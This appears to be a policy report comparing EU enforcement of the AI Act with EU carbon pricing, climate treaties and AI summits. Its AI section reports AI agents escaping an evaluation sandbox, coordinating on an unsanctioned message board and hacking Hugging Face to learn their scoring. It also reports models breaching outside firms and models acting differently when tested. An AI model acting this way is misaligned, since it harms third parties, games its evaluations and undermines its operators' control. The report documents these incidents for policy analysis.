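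The fixed sum of €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover only for companies with sales below €500 million. A company with sales of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion. Even that might not deter a developer in a close race. If it gained 2% of its annual turnover by rushing a release, and kept the gain, a 3% fine would outweigh the gain only if the chance of paying the fine were above two-thirds. An order to withdraw the model would hurt far more, because the developer would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted. But the order would also cut off European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission may hesitate to issue it.

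In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who advise on how to classify and evaluate models and can alert it to systemic risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Most work in universities and serve for two years, according to the European Commission.

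Outside contractors do some of the technical work. The AI Office has invited bids for help with AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Lucilla Sioli, the Office's head, has described the contract as a way to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement, alongside a network of evaluators (Sioli, in *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*).

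### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. A law firm's guide on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

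More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 other companies on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work and how much time it needs.

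AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. It does not imply that a company has broken the law. But by the time it made the requests, the Commission already had a specific reason to ask about security.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

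Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had guessed credentials and entered the systems of three companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, since nothing suggests that the developers were unable to shut the agents down. But the agents acted against their operators' intentions, and other organisations bore the consequences.

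Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies briefed the Commission before going public about the incidents. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

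The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

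The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the attacks on Hugging Face's servers took place in such conditions. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to trials that a developer plans, and nobody planned these attacks. The Commission's case would be much easier to make for any model that was already on sale, because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. It could also argue that a company that let its agents escape had failed to assess its risks properly, an approach that people familiar with the matter described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

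According to the same people, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had officially "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. If the courts side with the lawyers, the EU will be able to regulate the models that companies sell but not the experiments in which they first discover what a model can do. This may not matter much for misuse, since criminals can mostly use only the models available to them. It would matter more for loss of control, because the law would not cover the period when developers know least about a new model.

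### What the AI Omnibus changed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce these rules, the EU was postponing others. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

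Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The duties most relevant to existential risk therefore remained in place, with one exception. The high-risk category includes AI that helps to run critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies, so the detailed rules against the failure of vital systems that rely on AI, one of the routes to catastrophe, will arrive 16 months late.

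### The Dublin debate

On 13 November 2026 the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government, met in Dublin for its first strategic debate on AI. Estonia and Finland asked for a joint response to AI incidents. The AI Act requires companies to report incidents to the Commission, but a report does not stop an attack in progress. If AI agents broke into hospitals in several countries at once, national cybersecurity teams would have to contain the agents and share what they knew within hours, while the shortest reporting deadline in the Code of Practice is two days.

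The European Council sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws, so a joint response would still need a proposal, money and the cooperation of national authorities. Governments also guard their powers over national security, so they could be reluctant to share details of an attack on their systems.

### Objections to the EU's approach

Critics argue that the AI Office depends too much on what developers tell it. Companies count their own training operations, test their own models and report their own incidents. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked the EU in an open letter to the European Council to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example on compute and test results. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the letter. According to Uuk, it urged the Commission to use all its powers where necessary, up to fines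 and removal from the market.

The AI Office can test a model itself and punish a false statement. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. These tools may well expose a company that lies about a model it sells, but they are much less likely to reveal a model it has kept secret. The EU has no register of advanced chips. According to the guide on Mondaq, its power to inspect premises applies to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Most frontier developers also train their models outside the EU. The AI Office is therefore more like a tax authority, which relies on declarations and audits some of them, than like the IAEA.

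It is also small. The two units that matter most for advanced models had 71 people between them in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit has roughly four people for each of the ten or so companies it sent questions to, and those companies employ many more researchers at far higher salaries.

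The Commission responds that the law places most of the work on developers, and that the Scientific Panel and contractors add expertise. This is reasonable for routine supervision, but a contested investigation is harder to outsource. Officials have to evaluate a model, defend their findings against the company's lawyers and finish before a newer model makes the case irrelevant, and part-time advisers can do little of this for them.

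In July 2025 more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. They called the rules unclear and said that the Code, then unfinished, went beyond the law (The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025)). The Commission refused, but the Omnibus later gave companies much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems.

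The objection has less force against the rules on systemic risk. They apply only to companies that can afford to train very large models. Few of these companies are European, and Mistral signed the Code anyway. A bank or manufacturer that builds on an American model does not take on the developer's duties simply by using it, and it gains a right to information about the model's limits. The rules could still harm Europe if developers delayed their releases there or withheld their best models. Virkkunen sees a danger that fierce competition will lead companies to sell models they have not tested enough.

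The exclusion of military AI leaves another gap. A company that puts a model on general sale keeps its safety duties even if an army also buys the model, but the Act does not govern how the army uses it. The Act also does not cover AI systems supplied exclusively for defence. A government could therefore connect AI to its nuclear early-warning system without asking the AI Office, and the EU could not prevent this by restricting access to its market.

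## Regulating through a large market: EU carbon prices and the border charge

The EU has used its market to limit climate change for much longer than to regulate AI. Since 2005 large polluters have needed a permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and since January 2026 the EU has also charged for the carbon emitted in making some imports. Emissions are easier to regulate than AI because regulators can calculate how much a power station emits from the fuel it burns, then set a limit in tonnes and let companies trade permits within it.

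### The targets

The European Climate Law of 2021 requires the EU to cut its net emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2050, as The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament sets legal path to 90% emissions cut by 2040* (2026) explains. Net emissions are total emissions minus the carbon that forests, soils and machines take out of the air. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) added a binding cut of 90% by 2040.

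From 2036, international credits may supply up to five of those 90 percentage points. The EU would pay for an emissions cut in another country, under the rules of the Paris Agreement, and count it towards its own target. It could then emit up to 15% of its 1990 level in 2040, instead of 10%. A credit helps the climate only if the cut would not have happened anyway and the host country does not count it too. The regulation calls for safeguards on both points but leaves the details to later laws.

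The Commission must report on progress every two years from March 2027. It may propose changes to the 2040 target, for instance if forests absorb much less carbon than planned.

The EU is behind schedule for its 2030 target. Its emissions have fallen by 40% since 1990, according to *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), a Carbon Brief article that uses European Environment Agency data. In 2025 they fell by only about 1.6%, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026*. By a rough calculation, they would have to fall by more than 5% a year to meet the target. The Climate Law itself places no duty on companies, so the EU needs other laws that apply to those who burn fuel.

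### How the permit market works

The most important of these laws set up the Emissions Trading System (ETS). It covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which together produce about 40% of the EU's emissions. Each permit, officially called an "allowance", lets its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The EU sets a yearly limit, or cap, on the number of permits it issues.

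The cap falls by 4.3% a year until 2027 and by 4.4% a year from 2028. These are percentages of a fixed historical amount, not of the previous year's cap, so the cap drops by nearly the same amount each year, roughly 85 million tonnes, and would reach zero around 2039.

Governments auction about 57% of the permits, which raised €43.2 billion in 2025, and give the rest to industry free. Most electricity producers have to buy all of theirs. A factory's free permits depend on a benchmark, which *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026) describes as the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of plants. Suppose the benchmark is one tonne of CO2 per tonne of product, and a factory emits 140,000 tonnes of CO2 to make 100,000 tonnes of product. It gets about 100,000 free permits and has to buy 40,000. Each tonne of CO2 it cuts saves it the full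 price of a permit, because it has one fewer to buy. Free permits therefore preserve much of the reason to cut emissions, even though, according to Agence Europe's *ETS*, they cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average.

Each company reports its emissions for the year, and an independent verifier checks the figures. By the end of the following September, the company must surrender one permit for every tonne. If it falls short, it pays a fine of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013. It still owes the missing permits, so it cannot save money by paying the fine instead of buying them. Permits cost a little over €80 each in the third quarter of 2026.

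A recession can leave so many spare permits that the price falls too low to change what companies do, as happened after 2008. The EU has used a market stability reserve since 2019 to prevent this. When there is a large surplus, the EU withholds up to 24% of it from the next year's auctions and places those permits in the reserve. When permits are scarce, it releases some. The EU is withholding about 190 million permits between September 2026 and August 2027, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase* (2026).

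The EU also cancels permits if the reserve exceeds a threshold. Without cancellation, a country that closed a coal power station would free up permits for someone else to use later, and total emissions might not change. The EU has cancelled more than three billion permits since 2023. In October 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million permits (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The Commission had wanted to suspend cancellations indefinitely.

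### Why trading lowers the cost

Suppose two firms emit 100 tonnes each and the government wants to cut the total to 160, so it gives each firm 80 permits. Cutting a tonne costs Firm A €30 and Firm B, which has older equipment, €120. If they cannot trade, each must cut 20 tonnes. If they can, Firm A cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to Firm B for €80 each.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
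|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | €600 | €2,400 | €3,000 |
| Cost of cuts with trading | €1,200 | €0 | €1,200 |
| Permit sales | receives €1,600 | pays €1,600 | €0 |
| Final cost with trading | gains €400 | €1,600 | €1,200 |

Total emissions are 160 tonnes in both cases, but trading saves €1,800 and leaves both firms better off. Any permit price between €30 and €120 would have this result. The government does not need to know which firm can cut more cheaply, because each firm compares its own costs with the permit price. In a real market, each further tonne usually costs more to cut, and trading continues until the last tonne each firm cuts costs about as much as a permit.

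### Carbon leakage and the border charge

A steelmaker that pays for its emissions may lose sales to a foreign rival that does not, or may move production abroad. Emissions then fall in Europe and rise elsewhere, which is called carbon leakage. The rise may be larger than the fall if the foreign plant is dirtier. The EU first responded by giving producers free permits, but governments then lose auction revenue, and much of the cost of carbon is left out of the price of steel.

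The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is meant to replace free ETS permits. Importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in producing these goods. The Commission sets the certificate price at the average price of permits in ETS auctions. For the third quarter of 2026 this was €82.32 per tonne of CO2, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). Importers can start buying certificates for 2026 imports in February 2027.

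While European factories still get free permits, importers get a matching deduction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets the method for calculating it. In simplified form:

charge = (emissions − free share × benchmark) × certificate price − carbon price paid abroad

Take a tonne of hot-rolled steel coil from a blast furnace, and suppose that making it emitted 2.4 tonnes of CO2. The benchmark for such steel is 1.370 tonnes, and the free share in 2026 is 97.5%:

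(2.4 − 0.975 × 1.370) × €82.32 = 1.064 × €82.32 ≈ €88

If the manufacturer had paid a carbon price of €10 per tonne of CO2 at home, with no rebate, it would have paid €24 for this steel's emissions, and the importer would owe about €64.

In 2026, the importer pays for 2.5% of the benchmark plus all the emissions above it, much as a European steelmaker with the same furnace would. The charge can therefore be larger than the often-quoted phase-in share of 2.5% suggests. An importer buying from a foreign plant that only just met the benchmark would pay a charge of less than €3 a tonne. As the free share shrinks, the gap between clean and average plants matters less, and everyone pays for more of their emissions.

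| Year | Free share | Charge on the same steel, at €82.32 and with no carbon price abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €88 |
| 2028 | 90% | €96 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €139 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €168 |
| 2034 | 0% | €198 |

An importer without verified data from the factory has to use default emissions values, which include a mark-up and can be severe. Eurometal's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* (2026) put the charge on Indian hot-rolled coil at €254.13 a tonne in the first quarter of 2026, which implies emissions of about 4.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The defaults give exporters a strong reason to measure their emissions, but a small foreign firm may struggle to pay for this.

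CBAM also leaves two ways for leakage to continue. European steelmakers that export will lose their free permits and then compete abroad with rivals that pay no carbon price. And a manufacturer can avoid the charge on steel by making a finished product, such as a machine, outside the EU and then importing it. The EU plans to extend CBAM to more finished goods and to deal with exports.

### How much the permit market has cut emissions

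Emissions from the sectors in the ETS have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). They fell by another 2% in 2025, while emissions from the sectors under separate national targets, such as road transport and farming, hardly changed. Some of the fall since 2005 would have happened without a carbon price, because governments also subsidised wind and solar power over those years and the financial crisis cut industrial output.

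Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans tried to isolate the system's effect in a 2023 article in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*. A plant falls under the ETS only if it exceeds certain size limits, so two similar factories in one industry may be on opposite sides of the line. The economists matched covered plants with similar uncovered ones, using emissions data from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. They then compared how emissions changed in each group:

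effect of the ETS = change at covered plants − change at uncovered plants

Comparing plants covered by the ETS with similar uncovered plants removes the effect of a recession that hit both groups equally. By this comparison, the ETS cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no sign of harm to the companies' revenue or employment. The method works less well for big power stations, which produced much of the overall fall, because there are hardly any uncovered plants to match them with.

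Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin compared whole sectors instead, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. They estimated that the system prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of total EU emissions, even though permits were cheap for most of that time. A later study of French manufacturers by Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found emissions cuts of 14–16% and no evidence that the firms had shifted their emissions abroad. But these firms had plenty of free permits, so the finding on leakage may not hold once those are gone.

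Dwyer cites a much larger estimate from the London School of Economics, a 41% reduction in industrial emissions in 2021–23, or about 800 million tonnes a year. The price of a permit rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, so the effect has probably grown. But larger estimates depend more on assumptions about what companies would have done without the system. The evidence for a cut of around 10% in the early years is firmer.

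### The delay for heating and road fuel

A second permit market, ETS2, will cover fuel for buildings, road transport and smaller industries. Fuel suppliers will have to buy the permits and will pass on most of the cost to drivers and households. The EU has postponed its start from 2027 to 2028.

Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia oppose ETS2 because many of their poorer citizens still heat their homes with coal. In November 2026 they warned the Commission of an extra burden of tens of billions of euros, according to European Pravda (2026). At €45 per tonne of CO2, petrol would cost about 10 cents more per litre, and a household that burns three tonnes of coal each winter would pay roughly €300 more a year.

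Supporters point to a Social Climate Fund, which should provide at least €86.7 billion by 2032 to help vulnerable households and pay for measures such as insulation. Ministers have also agreed that if the carbon price exceeds €45 in 2020 prices, the EU can release 40 million extra permits, twice as many as before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. Germans already pay a national surcharge of €65 per tonne, and Germany wants the other countries to follow. The fund could protect most poor households, but only if governments get the money to them before their bills rise.

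### Pressure to weaken the main market

In March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the ETS an "existential risk" to key industries. European companies pay about four times the world average for their CO2 emissions, according to European Pravda. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries wanted the Commission to keep the system strong, partly because companies that had already invested in cleaner plants were counting on a high carbon price.

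The Commission proposed a compromise in July. The cap would fall by 3.7% a year from 2031 to 2035 and by 1.7% from 2036 to 2040, so the EU would go on issuing permits into the 2040s. Free permits for industries under CBAM would end in 2038 instead of 2034. Companies would have to invest in cutting emissions in the EU to keep receiving free permits.

The environmental group WWF estimates that the proposal would allow two billion more tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, puts the figure at 1.4 billion. The Commission replies that the plan is consistent with the 90% target. The plan could meet that target and still add to warming, because the target fixes emissions in 2040, while warming depends on the total emitted over all years. Two billion tonnes is about two weeks of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions, so the direct effect on the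 climate would be small. The proposal could do more harm by weakening the system's credibility, because a company that expects the next cap to be loosened has less reason to replace a furnace that will last for decades.

The proposal also relies partly on international credits, but the EU may not be able to buy credits of sufficient quality. If they are unavailable, the cap would fall by 2.7% a year from 2036 instead of 1.7%, according to ICAP (2026), an organisation of governments that run carbon markets.

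In November negotiators provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million more free permits between 2026 and 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*). The extra permits mostly change who pays, since free permits normally come out of the same cap. But a slower fall in the cap lets companies emit more. At a meeting that begins on 11 December 2026, environment ministers are due to discuss how soon industry's emissions must reach zero. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that a leaked draft contained further concessions on free permits and credits.

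### Objections from outside the EU

Brazil, China, India and South Africa jointly objected to such border charges at the UN climate talks in 2024. Developing countries argue that rich countries should carry more of the cost because they caused most of the warming so far, but that CBAM, whose revenue the EU keeps, makes steelworkers in India pay for a European policy.

The EU replies that it charges its own factories the same price, and that a government can keep the revenue by introducing its own carbon price. The overall cost is modest for most countries. CBAM covers only 0.7% of Vietnam's exports, according to the Canadian research institute IISD (2026). But about 20% of Vietnam's steel exports go to the EU, and the default values add roughly €87–150 to the cost of a tonne of flat-rolled steel. The complaint about revenue is the hardest to answer, but the EU could address much of it by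 spending the proceeds on cleaner factories and emissions monitoring in the poorest exporting countries.

The most basic limit is that the EU produces only about 6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Its 1.6% cut in 2025 took about 0.1% off the world total, which still rose by 0.7% that year. Even if the EU emitted nothing, that could not by itself keep the climate away from dangerous tipping points.

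Supporters reply that European demand makes clean technology cheaper for everyone, and that some governments have adopted carbon prices partly in response to CBAM. The charge may also lead foreign factories to cut their emissions. But a steel company with one clean plant and one dirty plant would find it easier to send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which means it pays less at the border without cutting its emissions.

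## The case for national pledges, scientific panels and summits

Many governments will not accept a binding cap on their emissions or foreign inspectors in their data centres. Supporters of pledges and review think such governments can still be persuaded to act. A government that has announced a target and must regularly explain its progress to others risks embarrassment if it does nothing. Shared scientific findings make inaction harder to excuse. And because each government chooses its own commitment, few have a strong reason to stay out.

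Climate diplomats came to favour national pledges after trying binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused new limits for the second period, which began in 2013. By then the countries with binding limits produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. A 30% cut by those countries would have lowered the world total by 4.5%, while a 6% cut by countries that produce 90% of emissions would lower it by 5.4%.

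Wide participation helps limit climate change because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it comes from, so each country's cuts reduce the total harm. But if one AI developer loses control of a sufficiently dangerous system, restraint by all the others may not help.

### The Paris Agreement's cycle

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which nearly every country has joined, governments aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Each government writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and the agreement sets no emission limit for any country. A cycle of reporting and review should then lead each government to make a stronger pledge.

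In November 2025, the EU pledged to cut its net emissions by 66.25% to 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035. The lower figure is on a straight line from its 55% target for 2030 to net zero in 2050. The higher one is halfway between the 2030 target and the 90% target for 2040.

Every two years the EU has to report its emissions and its progress towards its pledge. Experts from other countries check the figures and recommend improvements, but they may not judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough. Other governments can then question the EU in an open session. Every five years the parties also hold a global stocktake, in which they assess their collective progress, not that of individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels, and the second is due in 2028, in time for the next round of pledges.

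| Step | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge, every five years | Prepare and submit one | How large the cut is |
| National measures | Pursue measures aimed at meeting the pledge | Whether they succeed |
| Report, normally every two years | Account for emissions and progress | Nothing for most countries; the poorest and small islands have more freedom |
| Expert review | Take part | Whether to follow the recommendations |
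| Stocktake, every five years | Hold it, and use it to inform later pledges | What each country should change |
| Next pledge | It "will" go further than the last | Lawyers disagree on whether "will" creates a duty |

Negotiators chose the verbs in the Paris Agreement with care. In the last hours of the talks, the United States objected to a sentence under which rich countries "shall" set emission targets for their whole economies, because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent, and the final text uses "should" instead.

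The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take up a case when a country submits no pledge or report, but not when its pledge is weak or it misses its target. The agreement also requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges. None of the others faced a penalty, including the EU, which was almost nine months late.

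### What the International Court of Justice added

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously rejected the view that the Paris Agreement lets a government make a nearly worthless pledge, although the agreement seems to allow this when read on its own. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court what international law requires of states on climate change, after law students from the Pacific islands campaigned for a ruling and Vanuatu took up their cause.

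They first found that the Paris Agreement gives each party some freedom in writing its pledge but requires due diligence, meaning the effort a responsible government with its means would make. The pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal. Countries that have emitted more and have greater means must do more.

The Court then turned to customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as legally required. It obliges every state, including those that never joined a climate treaty or have left one, to take care to prevent significant harm to the environment. A government that fails to protect the climate, for instance while licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, may therefore be breaking the law. It could owe compensation if the injured state proves a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the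 damage.

An advisory opinion is not binding. It has no defendant, and the Court cannot use it to order a payment or a cut in emissions. To obtain a binding judgment, Vanuatu would have to sue a particular state, and neither China nor the United States accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general. The opinion will probably have most effect in national courts, whose judges may adopt the Court's reasoning and can give orders to their own governments, though this helps campaigners mainly in countries where governments obey their courts.

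### How the climate panel produces a report

The facts behind these pledges come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 governments that assesses published research but does none of its own. Governments agree on a report's outline and nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose among the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and the authors must respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and responded to about 78,000 comments. The authors also use fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

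Finally, government delegates meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and any government can block a sentence. The authors can reject any change that contradicts the full report, so delegates can soften or delete a finding but cannot add one that the report does not support.

The approval procedure is slow and tiring, but it makes governments share responsibility for the result. In 2021, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters approved the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet, which made it hard for their negotiators to dismiss the science as a Western opinion afterwards.

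Getting governments to approve a summary can mean leaving out information. In 2014 delegates cut charts showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary, although the material stayed in the full report. Approval also does not guarantee support. At the 2018 climate conference, four governments, including Saudi Arabia and the United States, refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

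### AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement, but governments have copied parts of its approach. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries jointly warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). As ministers told the UK Parliament, the summit also led to a regular scientific report, and Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests AI models.

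Governments came closest to something concrete at the next summit, in Seoul, where they agreed to propose shared thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives as examples the ability to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Governments were to discuss the proposals at the following summit, in Paris.

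Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and China's Zhipu, made their own promises in Seoul, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The law firm Freshfields explains that each company promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These commitments resemble Paris pledges because each company sets its own limit and no outside body can punish it for breaking its word.

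| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What governments agreed | What companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study and discuss frontier risks together | Some published their safety policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | To propose shared thresholds for severe risk | Safety frameworks with self-set limits |
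| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China but not the US or UK | A public-interest AI platform and research on jobs | Much of a €109 billion investment drive in France |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first, including the US and China | Non-binding principles on access, trust and inclusion | Data on how people use AI, tests in more languages, and large investments |

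France shifted the summit's focus from safety to AI adoption and investment, and invited more than 1,000 people, compared with about 100 at the British summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* finds that safety almost disappeared from the official documents. Britain declined to sign the declaration partly because it did not address national security enough, while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and diversity. The declaration did not contain the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

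The New Delhi summit brought the United States back, but with a text that required little of it. India expected more than $200 billion of investment to follow (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed loss of control of AI more urgently than ever, but that the official outcome left it out. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, with prosperity and safe use as its two priorities (BAKOM, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

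### Two scientific panels for AI

Yoshua Bengio chairs the scientific report that began at Bletchley. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than 100 experts and has an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which weakens safety testing. They also reported that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

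Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members come from every region and serve for three years, independently of governments and companies (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). The General Assembly asked them to inform policy without prescribing it, and excluded military AI from their mandate. They concluded in their preliminary report of July 2026 that most countries, even rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A fuller report is due in 2027.

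Neither group needs governments to approve its summary line by line, so each can publish within months and state its findings bluntly. However, a government that dislikes the findings can dismiss them more easily than if it had helped write them.

Governments discussed the UN panel's findings in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the two chairs later published a summary (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The EU's diplomatic service puts the number at more than 170 (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026)). This turnout supports the claim that nearly all countries will attend a forum that imposes no binding duties. Their priorities differed from those of other participants, though. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building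 their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a more permanent body, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

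The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Members agree on standards by consensus and submit to peer review, in which officials from other countries examine how a member has carried out the agreed reforms and publish their findings. Each year the FSB also lists the roughly 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Under its charter, none of this creates legal rights or duties.

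The FSB nevertheless has influence because its members can make rules at home. When it puts a bank on the list, national regulators require the bank to hold more capital and can fine or restrict it if it fails to. This works less well when a large member hesitates. After the United States delayed some of the final bank capital rules agreed after the crisis, the EU and Britain postponed parts of theirs to protect their own banks.

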